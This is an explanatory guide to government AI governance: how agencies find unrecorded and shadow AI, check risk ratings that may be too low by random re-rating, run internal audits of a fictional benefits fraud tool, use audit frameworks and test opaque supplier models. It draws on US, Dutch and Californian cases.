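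The obvious remedy is a contract term on advance notice, like the one the IRS manual tells teams to seek. OMB's 2025 purchasing rules also direct agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate. If an older contract lacks such a term, the agency can send the supplier a short questionnaire every year. The agency should ask which functions use AI, when the supplier added them, whether they are on by default, what data they process and whether a subcontractor provides them. The system's owner should read the answers and, where possible, keep new functions switched off until the agency has assessed them.

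Suppliers tend to advertise new AI features, so this method should work well for an assistant that appears as a button on the screen. It is less reliable for AI inside a service such as ID.me's, because a supplier that sells a result may see no reason to explain how it gets that result. The questionnaire should therefore go to service providers as well as software companies.

### AI that staff use without approval

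A claims officer who pastes a claimant's letter into a free chatbot for a summary has created an AI use case with no contract, licence or privacy file. Security specialists call such unapproved use shadow AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that it can expose an organisation's data (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). According to *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), employees of the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven leaked personal data about citizens and colleagues by putting it into public AI tools out of ignorance and convenience, and the extent of the leak was unclear.

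Several recent surveys suggest that the practice is common:

- Thomson Reuters found in 2026 that about 27% of government professionals used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34% across all industries.
- In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools, while only 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI.
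- In New Zealand, a union surveyed 900 of its members. As the NZ Herald reported, 94% described their use of AI as self-initiated, and 58% had not been told what information they must keep out of public tools.
- In the Netherlands, 55% of municipal employees used AI tools at work without formal guidelines or support, according to NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025).

These figures measure different things. Staff can start using AI on their own initiative, or use a public tool, without breaking any rule. Only the Thomson Reuters figure directly concerns unsanctioned tools, so about a quarter of staff is a better starting guess than half. Both Thomson Reuters and KPMG sell AI products or advice.

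Even that quarter may be too low. An article on Apolitical cites research on public servants and other employees who use generative AI secretly because the benefits outweigh the perceived risks of disclosure. People who hide a tool from their manager may also leave it out of a survey. An agency will get better answers if the survey is anonymous and asks about tasks, for example "What do you use to summarise long documents?" It should also ask what the approved tools can't do. Staff often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or because the policy is unclear, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*.

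An agency can check for AI use without relying on what staff admit by examining its network logs, which record the online services its computers connect to. The security team lists the web addresses of AI services, removes the approved ones, and counts the connections to each of the rest over a month. It can report the totals by unit instead of by person, which still shows where to ask questions and intrudes less on employees' privacy. If the claims department connected to an unapproved chatbot 3,000 times in March, the AI team can find out why.

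Logs also have blind spots. They can show that someone opened a chatbot, but often not whether that person summarised a claim or planned a holiday. They miss personal phones on mobile networks, and they may not distinguish an AI function from the rest of the approved software that contains it. Blocking unapproved services can make the count less complete if staff switch to their phones. TNO Vector found that many Dutch public bodies want to offer a safe alternative instead. Offering a good approved tool also helps an agency find unrecorded AI, because it can ask people who still use another tool what they need it for.

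### Estimating how much is still unseen

An agency that has searched for AI in two different ways can estimate how much both searches missed. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release a first catch, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose an agency's inventory lists 60 AI systems. A contract search, carried out without looking at the inventory, finds 40, and 24 of those are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains 24 of the 40 systems that the search found, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all the agency's systems, then its 60 entries are 60% of the total:

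estimated total = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The agency knows of 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 systems, so about 24 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that a system's presence in one list makes it no more likely to appear in the other. In practice, the same systems tend to be missing from both. A large, expensive system has a well-documented contract and an owner who attends the AI governance meetings, so it probably appears in both lists, while a small add-on in a regional office probably appears in neither. The systems found in both lists are then mostly the ones that are easy to find, and the 60% figure overstates how complete the inventory is.

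If the agency really had 150 systems and the two lists were independent, about 16 systems would appear on both (60 × 40 / 150 = 16), and the formula would give the right total. But if well-documented systems turn up on both lists and raise the overlap to 24, the formula gives a total of 100. The agency then believes that 24 systems are missing from both lists, when the real number is 74. Free chatbots make the error larger if neither list can contain them. In these conditions, the agency should treat the estimate as a minimum.

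Other mistakes push the estimate up. If four systems have different names in the two lists and nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 120. Tools that the agency's own programmers built also raise the estimate, because a contract search can't find them. If 12 of the 60 inventory entries are tools of this kind, the agency should leave them out and calculate 48 × 40 / 24 = 80 contracted systems, of which it already knows about 64. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the original estimate by nearly 20 in either direction.

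An agency could repeat the same contract search every year and, before adding the new finds to its inventory, record what share of the results were already there. That share may be more useful than the total number of results. If it rises from 60% to 85%, staff are probably registering more of their contracted AI without prompting. If it falls, the agency is acquiring AI faster than it records it. The check takes little work but misses tools acquired without a contract, so the agency would also need to record yearly figures for the staff survey and the network logs.

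## How does an agency find AI that has been rated too low in risk?

The most practical method is to have someone who had no part in the original ratings re-rate a random sample of low-rated systems. Agencies need this check because a low rating exempts a system from most required safeguards. Outside readers of the inventory can't tell whether anyone has ever tested a low-rated system, because OMB asks about testing only for deployed high-impact uses.

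At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a low risk rating left staff unable to trace a possible source of medical errors. VA lets employees use two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and clinicians were using them to help write patient records. VA's inspector general found in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) that VA had not rated the chatbots high-impact, although it had given that rating to a tool with similar functions, which listens to patient visits and drafts clinical notes. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), VA could not identify afterwards which records a chatbot had helped to write. If a chatbot had been leaving out drug allergies, staff who discovered one bad record could not have found the others. VA agreed to evaluate the chatbots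 as high-impact.

VA gave more than half of its use cases the high rating, so it is not generally reluctant to use it. A chatbot is hard to rate because its risk depends on what people ask it to do. The inspectors found 135 prompts that VA staff had shared on an internal channel, 79 of them clinical, so anyone who read the channel could have seen that the chatbots were no longer just office tools. OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses in bulk, including drafting documents and summarising long reports. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually, which they can do only if someone notices it.

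### The Dutch study of 2024

Dutch agencies also rate their own systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems, and interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth. The court's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) does not cover military or national security uses. The organisations listed 433 systems, including experiments and systems they had stopped using.

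The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reports that Dutch government organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of their AI systems. They classed most of the systems as minimal risk and had published only 5% in the public Algorithm Register. The auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating. The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, explained that the government assesses its own risks and that a minimal-risk system does not have to meet all the requirements.

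The study relied on what the organisations reported, and the auditors did not re-rate the systems. It therefore shows that many ratings had little to support them, but not how many were wrong. Many of the ratings were probably right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes. But one organisation told the auditors that it had provisionally classed simple AI as minimal risk and expected to reclassify some systems when it "got round to the actual classification".

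The court expected the EU AI Act to reduce some of the risks, because organisations would have to assess all their AI systems and meet extra conditions for high-risk ones. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone the high-risk duties for most public-sector uses, so Dutch agencies that want their ratings checked before December 2027 will have to arrange it themselves.

### How US systems escape the safeguards

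A US agency can decide that a system's output is not "a principal basis" for a significant decision. Under M-25-21, AI can be part of a decision process without meeting this test, and having a human in the process does not determine whether the test is met. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, but that it is much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

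Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had placed in the stricter category in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved out, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies explained more than half of the 32 moves by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight use cases moved into the stricter category.

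OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the August memo from the government's human resources agency, gives the clearest official account of the test. It advises officials to identify what actually justifies a decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the applicant's documents and reaches an independent conclusion from them. It is a principal basis if the official approves the output without checking the documents or merely repeats the AI's reasons.

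The memo covers only hiring, but a reviewer could apply the same reasoning to the invented benefits agency. Its tool is high-impact on two counts. Investigators paste the same sentence into every file, so nothing in the files shows independent judgement. The agency also stops payment before an investigator has looked at the claim, so the score is the only basis for that decision.

M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of AI that it presumes to be high-impact, including AI that detects fraud in government services. An official can overturn the presumption for a use by explaining the decision in writing to the Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons where the law allows. The 2025 inventories contain 110 uses for which the presumption was overturned. One is a tool that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families, which the Department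 of Health and Human Services (HHS) had classed as safety-impacting in 2024. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact,’* HHS now reasons that the tool only extracts key facts from notices. To check that reasoning, a reviewer would need to know what happens when the tool gets a fact wrong and whether anyone checks the original notice.

Some agencies lower an AI tool's risk rating without giving a reason. Customs and Border Protection did this with a mobile identity tool for travellers when the Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July 2026. It also erased the entries on the tool's safeguards, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports.

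The wording of M-25-21 may let an agency skip the written explanation. The presumption covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the listed categories, so an official who thinks the AI is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption does not apply. OPM takes the stricter view that agencies must document their reasons whenever they rate a use in those categories lower. An agency can adopt that reading as its own rule, so that reviewers at least have a written reason they can test.

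Calling a system a pilot can also remove its safeguards. Homeland Security's January inventory listed a licence plate tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement as operational since September 2025. In July the agency relabelled it a pilot without giving a reason and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Agencies should still apply the safeguards to pilots where practicable. To check a pilot label, a reviewer can compare the system's number of users and start date with what the Chief AI Officer certified.

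Few agencies use waivers, perhaps because a waiver creates more work than a lower rating. M-25-21 requires a yearly check of every waiver, but not of decisions that a system is not high-impact. The Chief AI Officer may reopen such a decision at any time, and an agency could require the officer to do so every year.

### How many systems are rated high-impact?

The 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact use cases, 12.3% of the total. Brookings calculates that a year earlier, 351 use cases, or 16.5%, were in the two categories that high-impact AI replaced. Part of the drop in share comes from NASA, which began listing research projects and went from 18 entries to 425, only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, still lower than the year before.

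The share of AI uses rated high-impact was 59% at VA, 36% at the Department of Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, but HHS gave that rating to only two of its nearly 450 uses. Different missions explain some of the variation, and a low share does not prove that an agency has misrated its systems. But HHS runs health programmes, and M-25-21 lists effects on human health as a reason for a high rating, so HHS's low-rated systems would be a sensible place to start checking.

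### California's report of no high-risk systems

California's experience shows why a central office should check low ratings as well as high ones. A 2023 state law requires a yearly inventory of automated systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with significant effects, for example on employment, health care or criminal justice. This test is broader than the federal one because a system only has to assist. Yet in the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies responded and none reported a high-risk system.

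Reporters quickly pointed to two likely omissions. The corrections department used COMPAS, software that scores prisoners' needs and their risk of reoffending. The employment department had used fraud scores over the 2020 holidays, when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The state's chief technology officer told CalMatters (2025) that his department let agencies interpret the law and relied on them to report accurately.

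The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and an unemployment fraud tool. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so the earlier answer of zero was wrong.

The technology department attributed the larger number to closer questioning of agencies, but it describes interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Ten did so at first, and six then withdrew their reports, which covered seven systems. Many of the withdrawals look reasonable, such as one for a camera system whose automated features were switched off. The other 165 agencies that completed the survey could send in late additions, but the department describes no interviews to test their answers.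 Any agency that had wrongly reported no high-risk systems would be among those 165, so interviewing even a random few of them would have been worthwhile.

### Re-rating a random sample

An agency could check its low ratings as follows:

1. The AI governance team lists every system without a high rating, including pilots and tools reported in bulk, and draws the sample with a random number generator. System owners have no say in the choice.
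2. A reviewer who neither set the ratings nor runs the systems examines how staff use each one. For a scoring tool, this could mean reading 20 recent cases and counting how often staff departed from the score.
3. The reviewer chooses a rating before reading the original justification, which could otherwise sway the result.
4. If the two ratings differ, a third person decides which is right and records why.

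The IRS's AI Assurance Team has suitable expertise, but the IRS manual brings it in only for systems already rated high-impact.

A sample of 59 is large enough to support a useful conclusion. Suppose that 5% of a large pool of systems have ratings that are too low. The chance that one randomly drawn system has a correct rating is then 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row do is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

or slightly less than one in 20. If more than 5% were misrated, a clean sample would be even less likely. A reviewer who finds no errors among the 59 can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pool are misrated. In a pool of 1,000 systems, that could still mean as many as 49.

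If the reviewer finds one error, the same calculation shows only that fewer than about 7.8% are misrated. To show that fewer than 5% are misrated despite one error, the reviewer would need a sample of 93. The agency should choose the sample size in advance. If it plans to stop at 59 when there are no errors and continue to 93 when there is one, it has two chances to pass, and the agency's confidence in the result falls to about 92.5%. Someone should also find out why the error happened and look for the same mistake in other systems from that unit.

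A smaller pool needs a smaller sample because each system checked is a larger share of the pool. In a pool of 100, the reviewer must check 45 systems and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than five in the pool are misrated. In a pool of 40, checking 31 without finding an error gives the same confidence that fewer than two are misrated. For a pool of 20, the required sample is 19, so the agency may as well check them all.

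These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every misrated system. A reviewer who catches only 80% of them and finds none in a sample of 59 can conclude only that fewer than about 6% of systems are misrated. Missed systems are a real concern because two careful people can disagree about whether a system meets the "principal basis" test.

The sample must also be random. The US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG) instead picked eight use cases whose descriptions suggested a high impact, and asked for the analysis behind their ratings. It reported in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. Choosing suspicious cases is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they are among the department's other use cases. Eight cases would also be too few,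 because even if the inspectors had chosen them at random and found no errors, they could have ruled out only error rates above about 31%.

### Why not re-rate everything?

The main objections to re-rating every system are cost and delay. CalMatters reported that California legislative staff estimated that a bill requiring risk assessments of the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A re-rating is much cheaper than a full assessment, but it takes up the time of the same few specialists. Delay matters because M-25-21 tells agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks, and OPM warns that failing to adopt AI may be making agencies' hiring less efficient.

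Checking only a sample of systems limits both the workload and the delay. If each re-rating takes a day, checking 1,000 systems would take one person more than four years, while checking 59 would take about three months. The systems can stay in use during the check, so it need not delay any projects.

But a sample finds only a few of the misrated systems. If 50 of the 1,000 have the wrong rating, a sample of 59 will find about three and miss the other 47. An agency should therefore decide in advance how many errors would justify re-rating the whole pool. It should also check the most doubtful groups in full, such as recently lowered ratings, overturned presumptions and long-running pilots, and leave them out of the random sample's calculation. This need not take much work, since the entire federal inventory contains only 110 overturned presumptions.

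Sometimes it is better to re-rate every AI use case than to start with a sample. USDA plans to require an impact assessment form for each use case to determine its level of impact. Its 2024 inventory included 82 operational use cases, and its inspectors found no documented reviews behind the ratings they checked, so there was little to gain from sampling first.

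## How is an internal audit of an AI system carried out?

Auditors choose a system, decide which standards it should meet, gather evidence of how it works in practice, and report where it falls short. For example, the fictional benefits agency could audit its fraud tool, which scores claims from 0 to 100 and stops payment on those above 80.

### Choosing a system and the criteria

An audit unit with time for three AI audits a year can't cover an inventory of 60 systems, so it chooses by risk. It asks how many people each system affects, how badly an error would hurt them and how easily they could get it reversed. It also looks for signs of weak oversight, such as a run of complaints or an impact assessment with blank fields. The fraud tool would rank near the top because it can leave people without income for months. But the ranking depends on the agency's own records, which may be wrong,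 so the unit could use one of its three audits on a system picked at random from the lower half of the list.

The auditors must then decide what counts as the system. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist from the European Data Protection Board, notes that one AI system may contain several algorithms and one service may contain several AI systems. At the benefits agency, one piece of software calculates the score and another stops the payment. An audit of the scoring software alone might find it fairly accurate and miss the delays.

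The auditors next set the criteria, which are the standards they will use to judge what they find. For the fraud tool, these would include the minimum practices in M-25-21, the agency's AI policy, the supplier's contract and any promises in the approval documents. Auditors at the IRS could use its own manual, in which the IRS calls for independent reviews of all high-impact use cases.

Sometimes no AI rule covers the harm that matters most. For example, M-25-21 doesn't limit how long an honest claimant may wait, but the agency may have a general service standard, such as payment within 10 working days. Before the auditors look at any waiting times, they should tell the fraud unit that they will use this standard. If they choose it afterwards, the unit can fairly object that the auditors picked a test they knew the tool would fail.

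### Collecting documents and following one claim

The auditors ask for the impact assessment, the original test results, the contract, a year of monitoring reports, the complaints file and the log of changes to the tool's settings. Where they can, they take records directly from the computer systems that hold them, because a folder the fraud unit put together contains only what the unit chose to include. They also check dates, because a test report created the week after the audit notice is poor evidence of a test that took place two years earlier, even though the report might be accurate.

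Auditors must also check whether the agency's figures are reliable before drawing conclusions from them. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the inspector general for the US tax system found the IRS's performance data on its chatbots unreliable.

The auditors then follow one claim from start to finish, which they call a walkthrough. They might find this history:

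1. A woman who has just moved house submits a claim on 3 March.
2. The tool gives it a score of 84 that night, and the payment software blocks the money a minute later.
3. An investigator opens the file on 9 June, finds nothing wrong and pastes in the usual sentence.
4. The agency releases the payment on 12 June, 101 days after the claim.

Under the written procedure, an investigator decides whether to stop a payment. The walkthrough shows that the software stops it and the investigator only decides when to release it. The auditors could not have discovered this by reading only the procedure or only the final decisions. But the walkthrough covers one claim, so to learn how often people wait 101 days, the auditors need the dates for all flagged claims or a random sample of them.

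### Was the control well designed, and did anyone perform it?

Auditors test separately whether a control would catch the problem if staff carried it out perfectly, and whether staff do carry it out. To test the design, they read the procedure, watch staff apply it to a case or two, and ask what would get past it. To test performance, they look for evidence that staff carried it out throughout the period under audit.

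| Control at the benefits agency | Would it work if staff performed it? | Did staff perform it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly check of the share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent | No. It does not measure delays to honest claimants. | Yes, in all 12 months. |
| Yearly test for bias | Yes. It compares results for different groups of claimants. | No. Nobody has run it since the analyst left. |
| Investigators' written reasons for agreeing with a score | Only in part. The form accepts any text. | In name only. In a sample of 40 files, 31 contain the same sentence. |

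The remedies also differ. The monthly check needs a new measure, because doing the same check more diligently would not help. The bias test needs an analyst. The written reasons need a better form and probably also investigators with enough time to think about each claim.

The number of items auditors examine depends on how often the control operates. A yearly test leaves one or two records, so the auditors read them all. If investigators do something thousands of times a year, the auditors draw a random sample. If 29 randomly drawn files all contain reasons, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of files lack them, by the same arithmetic as for risk ratings. This doesn't show whether the reasons are good, so someone has to read them to judge that.

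### Re-running the tests

The auditors can begin by repeating the test the agency relied on when it approved the tool. Suppose the agency ran the tool on 2,000 old claims and reported that 70% of those it flagged were fraudulent. The auditors should get the same figure if they use the same claims and the same version of the tool. If they get 58%, the fraud unit has to explain the difference. If nobody kept the claims or the old version, the auditors can't repeat the test, and they should report that as a weakness.

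Even a test that they can repeat exactly describes the tool as it was on the day of approval. The auditors therefore also run a new test on recent claims and split the results by group:

| Claimants | Claims | Flagged | Fraud confirmed | Flagged but honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house recently | 1,000 | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| All others | 9,000 | 270 | 216 | 54 |
| Total | 10,000 | 390 | 252 | 138 |

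Investigators confirmed fraud in 252 of the 390 flagged claims (65%), but in only 30% of the flagged claims from people who had moved. People who had moved made 10% of all claims but were 84 of the 138 honest claimants (61%) whose payments stopped.

The table is reliable only if the investigators' decisions were right. That is doubtful in an agency where investigators paste in their reasons, because some of them may be agreeing with the score without judging the case themselves. To check this, the auditors could remove the scores and original decisions from 50 closed files, give the files to an experienced investigator, and compare that investigator's decisions with the original ones.

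The table also contains no information about fraud that the tool missed, since nobody investigates claims with low scores. The auditors could ask investigators to check a random sample of these claims while payments continue. These checks take time away from more suspicious claims, so the sample has to be small.

To find out whether a house move raises the score, the auditors can copy 200 real claims into a test environment, change only the field that records a recent move, and score both versions. If 46 of the 200 claims rise above 80 after the change, the recorded move caused the increase, not some other difference between the two groups of people.

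### Interviewing the people who use the system

Interviews are the best way to learn why something happened. The auditors should speak to investigators as well as their manager, and ask to see recent work instead of asking whether staff follow the procedure. For example, they can ask an investigator to show them the last score he or she disagreed with. If the investigator can't remember one, the process probably involves little human judgement.

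An investigator might explain that she has 60 files to close each day and that the form won't let her continue until she types something. The auditors can check her account against the workload figures. They should check reassuring answers in the same way, because staff may sincerely believe that a colleague runs the bias test when no one does.

### Writing a finding

Auditors, including internal auditors, usually build a finding from four parts: a criterion, a condition, a cause and an effect. A September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS, contains all four. Targeted News Service gives the report's title as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes its results.

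- The criterion is what should be the case. In M-25-21, OMB requires the impact assessment for high-impact AI to address the quality and appropriateness of the data.
- The condition is what the auditors found. One of five cases had documents setting out the procedures used in testing, and the other four had no testing documentation.
- The cause is the reason for the gap. Officials in the IRS's research and analytics unit had not made it a priority to document or standardise their checks on data.
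- The effect is the harm that has followed or could follow. TIGTA warned that without written procedures, high-impact AI could produce inaccurate, biased or unreliable results, and so cause financial losses and damage the agency's reputation.

IRS managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the data. They may well have done so, and TIGTA's finding concerns the missing documents. But without a record, neither an auditor nor the next team to work on the model can tell how careful the check was or repeat it. The officials acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk.

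Five cases are too few to estimate what share of all cases are undocumented. Even if TIGTA had drawn them at random from a large pool, finding four undocumented cases would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The finding is still useful because each of the four gaps needed fixing, whatever the state of the other systems.

The stated cause, "They did not make it a priority", is the weakest of the four parts because it does not explain why. The unit may not have been given a template, or it may have been short of staff, as the IRS's AI governance team was in 2025. The reason matters because auditors base their recommendations on the cause. A template helps a team that did not know what to write down, but an understaffed team may leave it blank. TIGTA recommended a standard process for assessing data and a record of whether the data suit their purpose. According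 to Bracken, the IRS agreed and said it had already acted.

The report also criticised how the IRS was applying the wider safeguards for high-impact AI. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. The IRS committed to completing impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI "as of November 2026", seven months after OMB's deadline of 3 April. This suggests that some high-impact systems were running without a finished assessment. M-25-21 required the IRS to stop using those systems unless they had waivers or were certified pilots. An internal auditor at the IRS could now take the list of deployed high-impact systems and check each one for a completed assessment, its date and the signature of the official who accepted the risk.

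For the benefits agency, one finding might read: "The service standard is payment within 10 working days. Honest claimants whom the tool flagged waited three months on average. The software stops payments before anyone reviews the claim, and the fraud unit does not measure waiting times. In the sample year, 138 honest claimants, most of whom had recently moved, went without their money." Each sentence contains one of the four parts, so a manager who disagrees has to identify which one is wrong. Auditors normally show the draft to the fraud unit before they issue it so that the unit can correct factual mistakes.

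### Three frameworks for auditors

Auditors don't have to invent their questions. National audit offices have published several sets, which internal auditors can also use.

The Netherlands Court of Audit built a framework for the 2021 audit *Understanding algorithms* because no specific tool for auditing algorithms existed. The framework covers five perspectives, ranging from governance to ethics. Each audit question is linked to a risk, so an auditor can see why the question is there and skip it if the risk does not arise. The framework also comes as a spreadsheet that auditors can filter by principle, such as fairness or accountability, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*.

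None of the five perspectives is devoted to monitoring, so an auditor has to combine questions about who is responsible for it with questions about how the model performs. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) connected the two when it recommended that government agencies document their agreements on the use of algorithms and set up continuous monitoring. At the benefits agency, an auditor would look first for a document that makes someone responsible for measuring the fraud tool's results, and then for the measurements.

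GAO's AI Accountability Framework, also from 2021, treats monitoring as one of four principles, alongside governance, data and performance. It pairs recommended practices with questions and audit procedures. Under monitoring, an auditor asks whether the agency:

- has a plan for continuous or routine monitoring
- has decided how much drift it will accept, meaning change over time in the incoming data or in the model's performance
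- records the results of monitoring and any corrective action
- reassesses whether the system is still useful in its current setting
- has identified the conditions under which it could expand the system to new uses.

The item on drift is easy to test. The fraud unit might have decided that the tool should flag 3% to 5% of claims and that someone must investigate any month outside that range. The auditor finds those months and asks to see the investigations. If the unit never set a range, nobody can say when a change is large enough to need attention. The last item would have been useful for the IRS research model that two other units took over to select tax returns.

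The third framework is a white paper on auditing machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote it together. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper of its kind, based on the five offices' experience with software audits and pilot projects and on research. The white paper includes a catalogue of audit questions.

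The white paper is the most technical of the three. It directs auditors to monitor the model in everyday use by checking whether new data still resemble the training data, whether performance has declined, and whether the agency has people who can maintain and retrain the model. The last check addresses a problem raised in the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*: public bodies often depend on consultants or commercial products and may not understand the systems well enough to run them. The National Audit Office also warns that developers may focus on a numerical measure of performance at the expense of fairness, transparency or legal compliance. Beckstrom, of the Norwegian audit office, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that AI could lead to incorrect or discriminatory decisions on a mass scale.

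GAO's framework is probably the easiest starting point on monitoring for a unit auditing its first AI system, because it lists the expected practices together. The Dutch framework covers privacy and IT security more fully. The white paper is useful when the unit has someone who can retrain a model or read its code. All three predate the widespread use of chatbots in government, so auditors would have to add their own questions about problems such as invented facts in a summary.

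### What the Dutch auditors found in 2021 and 2022

The Dutch audits followed a public debate about discrimination and privacy. In February 2020, a Dutch court had ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system government bodies used to detect fraud, infringed citizens' privacy unacceptably.

For its 2021 report, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested its framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommended which applications from citizens to check, a system that spotted unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controlled entry to a building. Among all the algorithms that public bodies had supplied, the court found none that was fully self-learning and carried out policy without human intervention. Its recommendations included better information on the IT controls around each algorithm, such as who has access to it.

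The court started a larger audit in the second half of 2021 and published it in May 2022. It examined nine algorithms, of which three met all the basic requirements and six did not. Three of the six fell short in several respects:

- The police used the Crime Anticipation System to predict where and when incidents were likely. They had not checked it for bias.
- The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs. An outside supplier had developed it, and the office could not verify for itself that the assessments were correct. It had not examined the effects on privacy either.
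- The Directorate-General for Migration had also outsourced its algorithm. Like the identity office, it had no agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

These are failures of control. The court's point was that the police did not know whether their system was biased. The court did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so the six deficient ones do not show how common deficiencies were across the Dutch government. The court's 2024 study relied on self-reporting, so it could not establish whether these six had improved.

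### When the supplier withholds the model

Suppliers often refuse to reveal how a model works, citing trade secrets or security, but auditors can still test a great deal. In the case of the passport photographs, an auditor could collect 1,000 photographs, have trained staff judge which ones meet the rules, and submit them all to the algorithm. If it rejects 2% of acceptable photographs of light-skinned people and 9% of acceptable photographs of dark-skinned people, the identity office has a problem regardless of how the model works.

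US agencies are supposed to do something similar before deployment. Under OMB's M-25-21, an agency that can't see the source code, model or data must test in other ways, for instance by querying the system and observing its outputs, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Auditors can therefore expect an agency to have tested a high-impact system even if the supplier refused to show it the model. Querying the system directly is safer, because a supplier that receives the test data may report only its best run.

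The agency also holds plenty of evidence itself, including the claims that went into the fraud tool, the scores that came out, the decisions that followed and the complaints. The auditors can produce the table of recently moved claimants without anything from the supplier. They can also run the test with altered copies on their own, provided the contract allows the agency to submit test cases. They can examine every control that the agency's own staff perform, from the investigators' reasons to the settings log.

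A fixed set of test cases can reveal changes that the supplier has not announced. The agency runs the same 500 claims through the tool each month and compares the scores. If the tool normally gives the same claim the same score and 40 scores change in May, someone has altered the tool or its settings. This is harder with a chatbot, which may word its answer differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat each question and compare the range of answers.

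Outside testing can show that a house move raises the score, but it may not show why, or whether the fault lies in the training data. It can also miss a failure that affects one unusual claim in 50,000. To investigate these problems, auditors need the supplier's own test results, a report from an independent specialist who has seen the model, or a right of access. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, has suggested that regulators may have a role in ensuring that auditors get enough access to systems.

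An agency has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than afterwards. The Netherlands Court of Audit notes that the main requirements in its framework can serve as a basis for contract terms. The benefits agency could ask for a test environment, advance notice of updates, the supplier's test results and permission for its auditors to inspect the model in confidence. If an existing contract provides none of these, the auditors should report what they could not test and which risks remain unresolved as a result, so that the official who accepted the risk can decide whether to keep using the tool.

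## Why can monitoring run as planned and still miss a failure?

Monitoring misses a failure that doesn't change the figures staff watch. At the invented benefits agency, the monthly share of confirmed fraud looked normal throughout the payment delays.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates two versions of the problem. In the "incidental" version, the agency could detect the failure with data it already holds, but nobody has set up the measurement. The delayed payments are an example, because the agency records the date of every claim and payment. In the "structural" version, none of the available data could reveal the failure, so the agency has to collect new data. Fraud in claims that nobody investigates is an example. Incidental gaps are usually cheaper to close, and they made up most of the cases in three of the paper's six classes of failure.

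Bajaj also classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure is a poor guide to how often monitoring fails in general, because failures that an alert catches on the first day rarely reach a court or a newspaper, and those that nobody notices can't be included in any collection.

### Performance data that nobody checks

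The IRS unit that collects overdue taxes runs an automated chatbot and a live chat staffed by employees. Many of the figures used to monitor the two services were wrong or incomplete, according to TIGTA's June audit, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). The chatbot picks from preprogrammed replies and does not use generative AI, but an agency could easily monitor a newer chatbot with the same kinds of figures.

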